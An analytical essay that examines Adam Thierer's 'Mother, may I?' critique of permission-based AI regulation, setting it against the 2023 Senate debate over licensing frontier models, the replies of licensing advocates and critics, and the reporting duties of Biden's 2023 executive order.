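# Adam Thierer's "Mother, May I?" Critique of Permission-Based AI Regulation

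## What Thierer means by "Mother, may I?"

Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, argues that people should be free to build and release new technology without first asking a government for approval. He calls this principle permissionless innovation. He calls the opposite arrangement, in which innovators must wait for approval, "Mother, may I?", after the children's game whose players have to ask before every step. He has applied the argument to taxis, drones, genetic tests and, increasingly, artificial intelligence.

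Thierer has spent his career at free-market think tanks. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he recounts that he missed out on a parliamentary internship in 1991, went to the Adam Smith Institute instead, and worked on trade policy until a conversation about "this thing called the internet" led him to switch subjects. He later worked at the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, ran the Progress and Freedom Foundation, and spent 12 years at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. He is now a senior fellow at R Street in Washington.

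### Where the label comes from

Thierer was using the phrase by 2014. In the preface to *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he ranks education, social pressure and existing law above "bureaucratic schemes of a 'Mother, May I' (i.e., permissioned) nature". The abstract of *The Regulatory Turn in IP*, a Stanford law paper, also applies the phrase to copyright and patents, where an innovator may need a private owner's consent. *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"* (Manne, 2014) traces the term "permissionless innovation" to Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers. Cerf was thinking of private obstacles, while Thierer is concerned with the state.

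The book uses the label again in discussing a 2013 speech by Edith Ramirez, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Ramirez said that companies should not collect and keep personal data without an identified purpose. Thierer replied that entrepreneurs with a new use for old data would have to petition the FTC, and called this "Mother, may I" regulation. But Ramirez was describing a standard of conduct that a firm could have followed without asking anyone. So in 2014 Thierer was already applying the label to more than rules that literally require permission, which matters for judging what he says about AI.

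### The argument, step by step

Thierer's "Mother, may I?" critique begins with what he calls the permission question, which is whether a technology's creators must get officials' approval before they develop and deploy it. Under the precautionary principle, as he defines it, they must, and they cannot proceed until they prove that the technology will do no harm. His own default is "innovation allowed", with problems dealt with as they appear.

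Whether a new technology is allowed or forbidden by default determines who has the burden of proof. Because there is little evidence about a new technology, the side with that burden will often lose. Thierer places it on those who want to restrict the technology. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), he says that AI products should be "innocent until proven guilty", whereas a precautionary regime makes them unlawful by default. Much of his argument depends on this comparison with criminal trials. Courts presume innocence because punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go, but whether blocking a safe product is worse than releasing a dangerous one depends on the product.

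Thierer also argues that requiring permission prevents innovations whose absence nobody notices. He takes the idea from Frédéric Bastiat, the nineteenth-century French economist, who warned that people judge a policy by its visible effects and overlook what it prevented. Thierer's main example is the early internet, which the US government kept closed to commercial use until around 1990. People at the time had no way to know they were missing online shops and search engines.

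A smaller case shows more clearly how waiting for permission can harm a firm even when the regulator says yes. Free World Dialup, a start-up offering free calls over the internet, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to confirm that telephone rules did not apply to it. The FCC took 18 months to agree. Skype's foreign founders did not ask, and gained a two-year lead. Thierer's source is the start-up's own lawyer, and the delay may not have been the only reason the firm failed.

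However, prevention hides benefits as well as costs. If a reviewer stops a dangerous product, the people it would have injured never find out that they were spared. Bastiat's point is a reason for governments to count unseen effects, but it doesn't establish whether the unseen costs of prevention outweigh the unseen benefits.

The last step is to remedy the harm that does occur. Under tort law, a firm sells first and pays if a court finds it liable. Thierer calls this system "restitution-based, not permission-based". He adds contract law, class actions and the FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. For AI, Thierer also points to soft law, meaning standards and codes that guide behaviour without binding anyone,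 and to agencies' powers to recall products. If legislators insist on a new rule, he wants a benefit-cost analysis first and an expiry date 18 months to two years after enactment.

Thierer had applied this framework to AI before the current wave of chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, a 2017 Mercatus paper he wrote with Andrea Castillo O'Sullivan and Raymond Russell, recommended patience and the same default.

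### The exceptions

Thierer arranges responses to technological risk on a four-part scale: prohibition; anticipatory regulation, such as licences and mandates; resilience, which includes education and labelling; and adaptation, in which people learn by experience and social norms shift. He prefers the last two and wants governments to try them first, but he does not oppose all regulation.

The revised edition of *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) has a section on when precaution does make sense, because that is what readers of the first edition mostly wanted to know. Thierer writes there that a precautionary rule may be justified when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. His examples are uranium and bazookas. He also thinks the case for prudence is easier to make for human cloning and genetic experiments. He repeats the five conditions, joined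 by "and", in the later R Street Institute interview.

Taken strictly, the list would not cover Thierer's own examples. Someone who buys uranium will very probably do no harm with it, but governments restrict it because the rare bad case is terrible. This matters for AI because nobody can state with confidence the probability of the disasters that advocates of regulation fear most. A test that requires high probability rules those disasters out before anyone has weighed them.

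### Permission, notification and liability

Thierer's category of anticipatory regulation takes in licences and permits, but also administrative mandates, restrictive defaults and even industry guidance. These do very different things to a developer. Three kinds of rule need separating:

- A permission rule makes an activity unlawful until an authority says yes. Its main forms are licensing, which attaches to the developer or the activity, and pre-market approval, which attaches to a particular product, as when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a new drug.
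- A notification rule obliges a developer to tell the government something, but the developer need not wait for consent.
- A liability rule asks for nothing beforehand and makes the developer answer for harm afterwards.

Suppose a six-person company has built an AI agent that pays household bills. Once in 50,000 payments, the agent sends the money to the wrong account, and the company has not noticed.

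Under a permission rule, the company applies and waits, say, nine months, paying salaries with no revenue. The examiners will catch the fault before any customer loses money if they test enough payments. But the company may run out of cash first, and then the product disappears without anyone missing it, which is the loss that worries Thierer.

Under a notification rule, the company sends an agency a description of the product and its test results, then launches the same day. Some customers lose money. The agency at least knows whom to call when complaints arrive, and its staff might spot the fault when they read the file, but they need some other legal power to halt sales.

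Under liability alone, the company launches without filing anything. If a customer's rent payment goes missing, the customer complains or sues, the company refunds the money, and its engineers fix the fault. This works well here because the customer soon notices the loss and a refund repairs it. If the fault instead exposed medical records or helped a stranger make a weapon, paying afterwards would repair much less, and a six-person company might be unable to pay at all.

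Permission rules also vary in how much they cover. Thierer writes in *Bucking the 'mother, may I?' mentality*, an op-ed carried by the R Street Institute, that Apple needed no permit to produce the first iPhone. Apple did need FCC approval to sell it. That approval mainly concerns a phone's radio emissions. Steve Jobs told the launch audience in January 2007 that the company still had to get it, and the iPhone went on sale that June. A narrow and predictable permission rule may be only a small burden. Thierer's argument is strongest where the authority has wide discretion and no deadline.

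Several of the proposals Thierer criticises as precautionary are not permission rules. The table sorts four of them, three of which Thierer discusses in the 2023 study.

| Proposal | What it asks of developers | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| An "FDA for algorithms", an academic proposal | Approval before certain algorithms reach the market | Permission |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill in Congress | Large companies assess their automated decisions, reduce likely harms and file the results with the FTC | Notification, plus a duty of conduct |
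| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, White House, 2022 | Testing and public consultation before deployment, all voluntary | Soft law |
| Ramirez's 2013 speech on data | No collection without an identified purpose | Standard of conduct |

Thierer concedes that the Blueprint isn't binding and welcomes that, but he worries about what such documents turn into. He cites the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires federal agencies to write impact statements for major projects. The early assessments were a few pages long, but they now average more than 600. Projects have to wait while officials write them, so a requirement to report can come to work like a requirement to get permission.

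Informal pressure can also act as a permission requirement. Thierer recalls "regulation by raised eyebrow", in which the FCC hinted at its displeasure and broadcasters changed their programmes because the FCC also held their licences. A bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have required internet companies to apply to the FTC for a certificate to keep their immunity from suits over users' posts. A post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog to which Thierer contributes, describes the bill as "true 'Mother-May-I' style". A company without the certificate could have stayed in business, but many could not have borne the risk of being sued. De facto licensing means that no law requires approval but developers cannot in practice release a product without it. Thierer is right that it exists, but showing it in a given case takes evidence about what the agency can do to a firm that goes ahead without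 approval.

### The United States and Europe

Thierer cites three American internet policy decisions from the 1990s as proof that his default works. The government opened the network to commerce. In 1996 Congress passed the Telecommunications Act, which left the internet largely outside the old communications rules. Section 230 of the act shielded online services from liability for what their users post. In 1997 the Clinton administration declared in a published framework that the private sector should lead. By 2021 the digital economy accounted for 10.3 percent of US output and 8 million jobs.

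Thierer argues that Europe took a precautionary approach with its 1995 Data Protection Directive and that its internet industry fell behind as a result. He reports that 11 of the world's 15 most valuable internet companies were American and none were European. By 2024, he counted 18 American firms among the 25 largest digital companies. Some of his other figures are weaker evidence. Nine of the ten firms in a ranking of the most innovative companies were American, but those nine included 3M, General Electric and Procter & Gamble, which owe little of their standing to Section 230.

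Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, accepts that the gap exists but disputes its cause. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford attributes it mainly to a European market still split by national laws and languages, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy rules and attitudes that punish failure, and greater difficulty attracting foreign talent. Thierer's own evidence partly supports this account, since he cites a "deeply ingrained fear of failure" in Europe and a heavier stigma on founders whose firms collapse. Thierer treats these attitudes as bound up with policy, while Bradford treats them as a rival explanation. Because the two economies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

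The comparison is also a poor test of permission rules. The 1995 directive mostly set standards for handling data and required firms to notify a supervisory authority, with prior checks only for especially risky processing. Firms did not need a licence to start a search engine. From 2000, European law also conditionally protected hosting services from liability for users' content. Thierer has shown that a light regime was compatible with very rapid growth. It remains unclear how much of Europe's lag came from heavier rules, and how much of that part came from rules resembling "Mother, may I?"

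Better evidence comes from within the United States, where technologies faced the same capital markets, bankruptcy law and immigration policy. Thierer contrasts technologies "born free", such as personal computers and software, with those "born in regulatory captivity", such as broadcasting and wireless. Broadcasting and wireless did operate under permission rules. FCC licensing policy in the 1950s hampered DuMont, a would-be national television network, and viewers did not get a fourth national network until Fox in the mid-1980s. At a 1959 hearing the FCC laughed off an economist's proposal to auction the airwaves, but it adopted auctions in the 1990s. The contrast is imperfect, since radio signals interfere with each other and software does not, and since computing also benefited from rapidly improving chips. But it concerns the kind of rule Thierer criticizes, and it supports his view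 of the harm done by broad licensing more firmly than the transatlantic figures do.

His more recent cases further complicate the contrast between America and Europe. Thierer describes Amazon threatening to move drone research abroad while American aviation officials deliberated, and the FDA ordering the genetic-testing company 23andMe to halt sales. In both cases the United Kingdom, then a member of the European Union, was more welcoming.

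### Too early or too late

A problem now called the Collingridge dilemma underlies the dispute over defaults. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course cheaply but does not know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

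Thierer's case is strongest on the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. Regulators who act early are guessing, and Thierer recounts fears about cameras, caller ID and Gmail that faded as the public came to accept each one. The second half is harder for him. He grants that the internet brought unforeseen privacy and security problems and that "we are still devising solutions to many of those issues". He answers that nobody could have solved them in advance without stunting the technology. That may be true, but it is also what Collingridge would predict. Laws also become entrenched, which is the best reason for Thierer's expiry dates.

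The dilemma favours measures that produce information while change is still easy, rather than a standing default in either direction. Many of these measures fall between licensing and lawsuits, such as small-scale trials, reporting duties and approval for only a few uses. Thierer partly acknowledges this in the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), where he allows that the precautionary principle is "not always as rigid as its critics sometimes suggest", but his popular writing seldom reflects this. The Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* summarises a white paper in which Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir object to policy language that equates precaution with luddism. "Mother, may I?" invites a similar complaint, since it casts the regulator as a parent and treats every request for evidence as if it made the developer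 a child pleading for permission. The phrase does not describe a rule that makes a developer report its test results and then lets it proceed.

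## 2023: the case against licensing AI, and the replies

On 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI. According to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a speech in his own voice that he had never given. ChatGPT had written the words, and software had cloned his voice.

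Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power and asked whether Altman's tools should require a licence, as building a reactor does. Altman said yes, and agreed that the licensing agency should be able to revoke licences. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, wanted an FDA-style safety review before a company offers a system to roughly 100 million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses and saw no need for a new agency, but accepted that some tools might need a licence.

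Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences only for future systems much more powerful than the models of 2023. He said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training, though he would have preferred a list of capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules.

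Thierer published a post titled "Here Come the Code Cops" that day, according to his own list of writings. On 5 June he and Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, followed it with *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. A licence is the kind of rule that "Mother, may I?" most literally describes, though the article does not use the phrase.

Thierer and Chilson portray the senators as "chummy" with Altman and delighted that companies were asking for regulation. The transcript is more mixed. Senator Dick Durbin doubted that Congress could respond quickly or expertly enough. Blumenthal said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, whose earlier bill on internet companies had earned the "Mother-May-I" label, said agencies usually get captured by the interests they regulate. He allowed that an AI agency might be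 different, but asked why Congress shouldn't just let injured people sue. By September, though, Hawley and Blumenthal were jointly proposing a licensing regime. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint statement with the youth group Encode Justice, supported a tiered federal scheme like the senators'. Bills in 2026 again proposed approval before release.

### One agency for many uses

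Governments usually create an agency because a problem needs specialised knowledge. Thierer and Chilson argue that AI as a whole is not a single speciality. The risks of AI in policing or transport have little in common with those in music or gaming, and the people who understand each field work in existing agencies. The federal government already has over 430 departments. An agency with authority over every use of AI would make policy for the whole economy and become what they call a "shadow legislator".

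Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) supports part of Thierer's case, warning that an AI "super-regulator" could create redundant or conflicting jurisdiction. It recommends that developers report adverse events and undergo third-party audits overseen by the government. The government could then learn about risks without greatly enlarging its staff.

The expertise argument is much weaker against a licence for frontier models alone. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that could endanger public safety. An examiner would ask whether a model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon or evade human control, whichever industry ends up using it. Thierer and Chilson grant that AI has "a common core of technical knowledge", which is what such an examiner needs. Hirono raised a related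 problem with Montgomery's approach. The same tool can write a joke or an election fraud, so rules sorted by use may not separate the two.

Anderljung and colleagues point out that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Some rules require permission even during development. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and US laboratories must register before handling certain dangerous pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues nonetheless think that licensing suits only the highest-risk AI, where other rules appear inadequate, and that licensing the systems of 2023 could have been excessive. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* objects instead that licensing alone is insufficient, especially if it covers only efforts above a certain scale.

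The comparison with the FDA is older than the hearing. Andrew Tutt's 2017 law article "An FDA for Algorithms" likened black-box algorithms to complex drugs. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, took up the comparison in a 2024 study, attracted by the idea that companies would have to vet their systems for efficacy and harm before release. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), find that a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI badly because the regulated product is hard to define, the uncertainty about harm is too great to express in ordinary probabilities, and the risks may spread from one place to another. A drug is a fixed substance that a doctor prescribes for a known condition, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use and its developer keeps changing it after release.

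### Who would control the regulator

Thierer and Chilson's second argument is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. They think the risk is highest when a regulator writes rules for a single industry, partly because both the agency and the industry prefer to avoid disruption. Companies that help draft the first AI rules could raise their rivals' costs, and a new agency would probably favour today's leaders over alternatives such as open-source models. Two of the witnesses who favoured a new agency had raised similar concerns in May. Marcus warned that heavy burdens could "keep out the little players", and Altman said that a smaller company might not manage a burden OpenAI could handle.

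The arguments about capture and expertise are in tension, because narrowing the licence answers the objection about expertise but strengthens the one about capture. An agency covering every use of AI would deal with hundreds of industries, so no single one could easily control it. An agency that licensed only frontier developers would need a narrower range of knowledge, but it would face a handful of companies that knew more than its staff did. Thierer and Chilson's alternative is also vulnerable to capture, because it would rely on bodies that regulate particular industries, such as the Department of Transportation and the FDA.

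Advocates of licensing concede most of this. Anderljung and colleagues accept that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them and that an agency short of expertise is vulnerable to capture. They suggest waiting periods before officials take jobs in the industry, rotation of staff, independent experts, and subsidies for smaller developers. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies likely to hold the first licences. Thierer and Chilson describe this situation, in which people from such companies help design the rules, though it doesn't refute the proposal. AI Now, which quotes Thierer and Chilson's article, also lists capture among the dangers of the FDA model, along with "check-box certification", in which firms comply only superficially.

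Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, offers a different answer in the Knight Institute's *Licensure as Data Governance*, a 2021 essay about personal data and the AI that uses it. Pasquale would reverse the presumption that a company's data practices are legal. The burden of proof would fall on large firms, which would have to show that they met standards for security, accuracy and non-discrimination before they collected or used more data. The rules would start with the biggest firms and reach smaller ones gradually, if at all. As a model, Pasquale cites European proposals that apply only to platforms above a threshold of about 45 million users. Such a threshold addresses the complaint about costs to smaller rivals, since a start-up below it would pay nothing to comply. It does less to limit companies' influence over the agency, because the firms it covers would still have the most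 lobbyists.

### Contested values and weekly updates

Thierer and Chilson's next two arguments are against compulsory audits and impact assessments. These arguments are also relevant to licensing, because an agency would need similar tests to decide who gets a licence.

Thierer and Chilson argue that nobody can audit an algorithm the way an accountant checks whether the numbers in a ledger add up, because every system involves trade-offs among privacy, safety, accuracy and other values, and there is no scientifically correct way to rank them. They also fear that officials would use audits to meddle with speech on online platforms.

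How far this is true depends on the test. Whether a model can give a novice working instructions for making a pathogen is mainly a factual question, while whether it treats job applicants fairly depends on what fairness means. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that even the factual tests were immature in 2023, and Stanford HAI warns that terms such as "dangerous capabilities" are not self-evident or value-neutral. Pasquale's essay contains a partial reply. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders from using race, sex, marital status or receipt of public assistance in their scoring systems. People may disagree about the rule, but Congress has made the choice, and an examiner only has to check whether a lender obeys. Disagreement about values is a good reason for legislators to set the standards themselves. Thierer and Chilson's criticism would apply much more strongly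 to an agency with a vague instruction to make AI "responsible".

The other argument is that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many formal assessments would be obsolete before anyone finished them. Each required sign-off would also give opponents of AI another chance to block a product.

This would be a serious fault in a rule that covered every update. Anderljung and colleagues instead propose a licence to deploy a new frontier model widely, followed by lighter reassessments, perhaps every three months and before large changes. Altman testified that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. If government examiners had worked alongside the company during those months, they might have added little delay. But that assumes an agency can keep to a developer's timetable. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call pre-release approval a sound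 policy but worry that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

Remedies after the fact also involve delays. Pasquale complains that enforcement of privacy law often comes late, if at all, and that large firms pay fines equivalent to a parking ticket. Anderljung and colleagues would regulate development only for models that could do harm too serious for later remedies to repair. Their argument directly challenges Thierer's preference for restitution over permission.

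### Surveillance, falling costs and China

A licensing requirement has little effect if people can train powerful models without a licence. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports Thierer's view that catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, argue that licensing would be hard to enforce in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology five days after Thierer and Chilson's article. Malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so governments would have to make data centres report customers who use large amounts of computing power. But the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper.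 Training Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, took 384 graphics chips and 60 days, or about $800,000 at the lowest hourly price they cite. They conclude that licensing would help for a few years at most, after which too many people could afford to train such models for anyone to police.

Falcon itself would have fallen well below the threshold advocates had in mind. Anderljung and colleagues mention 10²⁶ computing operations as a possible cutoff. Even at the chips' peak speed, Falcon's training run would have reached only about 6 × 10²³, less than a hundredth of that. In 2023, a regulator could therefore have watched the few largest training runs without monitoring small developers. Thierer's objection on this point looks stronger over ten years than over two, because as algorithms improve, a fixed threshold lets more dangerous models through, while a falling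 threshold brings more people under surveillance. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and suggest lowering the threshold over time, which leads to the second.

Like Thierer, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose licensing, but for different reasons. Their main worry is that it would increase the power of a few technology companies, and they don't argue for a presumption in favour of innovation. If thousands of apps run on one model, a single security flaw exposes them all, and every employer may reject a job applicant whom the model scores badly. They want a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits to build and test advanced models, and they accept that open-source AI needs guardrails.

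The claims that governments cannot enforce licensing and that licensing would shut out competitors can both be true if law-abiding small developers give up while malicious ones carry on. That would be the worst result for safety. Much then depends on how many malicious developers could afford a frontier-scale training run.

The same problem arises across borders. TIME reports that Thierer doubts China would follow the same rules, and Thierer and Chilson warn that heavy regulation could make the United States lose its lead and send developers elsewhere. Altman also told the senators that a badly designed agency might slow American companies while China moved ahead. Anderljung and colleagues reply that a country can apply its rules to every model its residents use, wherever the developer is based. A company that wants American customers would then gain little by moving, but the rules would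 not stop someone abroad from using a foreign model to attack Americans. Altman hoped the United States could address that risk by using its power over the supply of advanced chips to press other countries towards common standards, which a domestic licence would not achieve by itself.

### Would the courts allow it?

Thierer and Chilson also make a free speech argument, writing that if code is speech, then algorithms are speech too. American courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it occurs. Pasquale answers that a licence for large-scale data processing resembles a parade permit, which protects public order without forbidding the parade.

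Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold an approval system for AI models. They draw on *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a 1990s case in which a programmer objected to needing a government licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal district court agreed that the code was speech. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, because people read and discuss them. It probably does not protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because these instruct a machine and express nothing to a human reader. Even if a court disagreed about the weights, they think a licensing procedure with proper safeguards would survive. Their view is a prediction, since *Bernstein* does not bind later courts and the law on software remains unsettled.

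They see a larger obstacle in administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. Congress would therefore have to pass a law before an existing agency could require AI developers to hold a licence.

### What the two sides disagree about, in numbers

A simple calculation helps to separate the disputes. The figures here are an illustration, not estimates of any real model. Reviewing a model before release is worth it if

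q × p × L > D + e × B

On the left, p is the chance that the model causes a disaster, L is the loss that later remedies cannot undo, and q is the chance that review prevents it. On the right, D is the loss from delay, e is the chance that the agency wrongly refuses a good product, and B is that product's value.

Suppose that p is 1 percent, L is $50 billion and q is one half. Review then prevents an expected loss of $250 million. If delay costs $100 million, and the agency has a 5 percent chance of refusing a product worth $2 billion, review costs $200 million. It pays, but only just, and changing one figure at a time can reverse the answer:

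| Change from the starting figures | Expected loss prevented | Cost of review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250m | $200m | Yes |
| L falls to $5bn | $25m | $200m | No |
| q falls to 0.3 | $150m | $200m | No |
| D rises to $250m | $250m | $350m | No |
| e falls to 1 percent | $250m | $120m | Yes |

Anderljung and colleagues' case depends on a large L, which is why they confine licensing to models that could do irreparable harm on a large scale. Most AI products, such as a music recommender or a spelling checker, have a tiny L and would clearly fail the test. Thierer and Chilson's points about expertise and subjective audits are mostly reasons to expect a low q, as are the arguments about evasion and China. Weekly updates and the loss of the American lead raise D. Capture raises e, because an agency that favours established companies will refuse more good products from their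 rivals. The formula leaves out some drawbacks of review, including the loss of privacy from monitoring data centres and the market power that Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

The two sides also differ over what to do when nobody knows p, the kind of uncertainty Carpenter and Ezell describe. With the other starting figures unchanged, review prevents more expected loss than it costs at any p above 0.8 percent. Thierer usually accepts precaution only when harm is highly probable, a standard that would rule out review at 1 percent, even though this calculation favours it. But advocates of licensing who can't tell whether p is 1 percent or 0.1 percent haven't shown that review is worth its cost, since at 0.1 percent it would prevent only $25 million of expected loss. Better tests of what models can do would narrow that range, and developers can run such tests and report the results whether or not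 they need a licence.

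## 2023 to 2025: the Biden executive order

On 30 October 2023, five months after the Senate hearing on licences, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so Biden relied on powers the president already had. Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, counted 136 deliverables, including 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. The direct duties on AI developers were in section 4.2.

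### What developers had to do

The Federal Register published the order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models." The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models met the definition even if their developers added safeguards.

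Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held their models' weights, and how they protected the training runs and weights from intruders. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Until Commerce set its own conditions, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned the first figure as a possible cutoff for stricter regulation, but Biden attached only a reporting duty to it. Section 4.2 did not require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model, or require models to reach a particular score in the tests.

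### Thierer's objections

Thierer responded the same day in an R Street Institute article, *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*. He accurately described the reporting duty as a requirement to notify the government and share test results, but he warned that the order as a whole could lead to the country "encumbering [AI innovators] with many layers of bureaucratic permission slips" before they could launch anything new. Neither this article nor his later testimony uses the phrase "Mother, may I?", but his objection to permission slips is the same criticism.

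Thierer warned that agencies could gradually turn voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into a "back-door regulatory regime". He thought the FTC, which Biden urged to do more about AI, could become the country's de facto AI regulator, and that agencies could use government contracts and grants to dictate how companies build their systems. But he praised the plan to make it easier for highly skilled workers to get visas, and he had no objection to agencies using NIST's framework as long as it stayed voluntary.

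In written testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024, Thierer said that Biden had flipped the Defense Production Act "on its head" by using it to restrain innovation when it was meant to encourage production. He called some other provisions "more reasonable", but said that the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". He wanted Congress to pass a national framework that relied on existing agencies and preempted conflicting state laws.

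Thierer was more careful under questioning. When Representative Eric Burlison asked whether the order had gone too far, Thierer replied, "It very well could," according to the House Oversight Committee transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Much of the October article is also conditional. A warning that an order could lead to permission slips may still be right if the order contains none, but it is also hard to prove wrong. "Guilty until proven innocent", however, is a claim about what the order already did.

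### Was reporting a form of permission?

Section 4.2 was a notification rule and, contrary to Thierer's argument, did not put the burden of proof on developers. A company that filed its reports could release a model with inconclusive or even bad results, unless some other law prevented it.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, defended the order on this ground in the Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024). "It doesn't limit what they can develop," he said, adding that it compelled companies to hand over detailed safety-test information before releasing their systems. That slightly overstates the duty, since section 4.2 required reports "on an ongoing basis" and set no deadline tied to release.

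Another witness at the House hearing, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, overstated the order's requirements much more. She said that developers would have to "submit to government-run red teaming" and that the order signalled a "seek permission first approach". Under Section 4.2, companies had to report the results of tests based on NIST guidance. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of certain tests they had conducted themselves.

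Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that the required reports would contain some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email the year before. Thierer didn't trust the Commerce Department to keep the data from foreign adversaries. He also said that officials had used such information in the past to intimidate people without due process.

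That last complaint is the most plausible account of how reporting could have become de facto licensing. An official who learns of a coming model and dislikes it can pressure the developer, much as the FCC pressured broadcasters. But section 4.2 gave Commerce no equivalent of a broadcast licence to withhold, although the department had other powers over the same companies, notably export controls.

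The Democratic side of the hearing mostly argued that the order was needed. Nicol Turner Lee, a Brookings scholar, called it "preparation" and said that clearer expectations would help companies innovate. Representative Ayanna Pressley called the charge of overreach "absurd", given the harm AI was already doing to privacy and civil rights. Representative Gerald Connolly said that Congress had passed 31 laws that session, half of them to name post offices, and that none of the 28 AI bills Chilson had mentioned was among them. He argued that when one branch of government fails to act on something urgent, the others have to. Representative William Timmons answered that a slow Congress doesn't give the president the right to legislate. Even if a rule was needed, Biden still had to find the authority for it in an existing law.

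### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It allows the president to move government orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue and to pay for new factories. Section 705 lets the president demand information needed to administer the Act, including information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

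Commerce set out its legal case in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It argued that military suppliers were already using AI in aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software, and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know who was building such models, how reliable they were, and whether an enemy could disable them. It also had to prepare for adversaries using similar models to develop weapons.

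Chilson, who gave the fullest reply, argued that the Act is an emergency power, but that Biden had named no emergency and set no end date for the reporting duty. He added that there was no shortage of AI to remedy, and that new paperwork would, if anything, discourage production. Twenty state attorneys general made a similar complaint to the Commerce Department. *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center brief (Mehra 2025), traces the Act's use from defence contracts under Truman to ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic, and also concludes that Biden exceeded his authority under the Act. In Mehra's view, Trump had already overstretched it to keep meat-packing plants open, as had Biden to speed up supplies of baby formula.

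The argument about emergencies is the weakest of these, because the Act, as Mehra quotes it, also covers defence needs "during peacetime". Thierer's claim that the order turned the Act upside down needs qualifying too. When asked at the hearing whether anyone had used the Act to extract information rather than to encourage production, he said, "Not that I am aware of." But Commerce already used section 705 to survey companies about their finances, research and supply chains, and Chilson acknowledges in written testimony that such assessments are the section's most common use.

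Biden's order was new in making the reports continuous and asking about the safety of commercial products. The Act easily covers a survey of whether the armed forces have enough suppliers, but it covers asking whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon only if one accepts Commerce's longer chain of reasoning. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* noted "mission creep" as economic policy merged with national security, but acknowledged that it might prove prescient.

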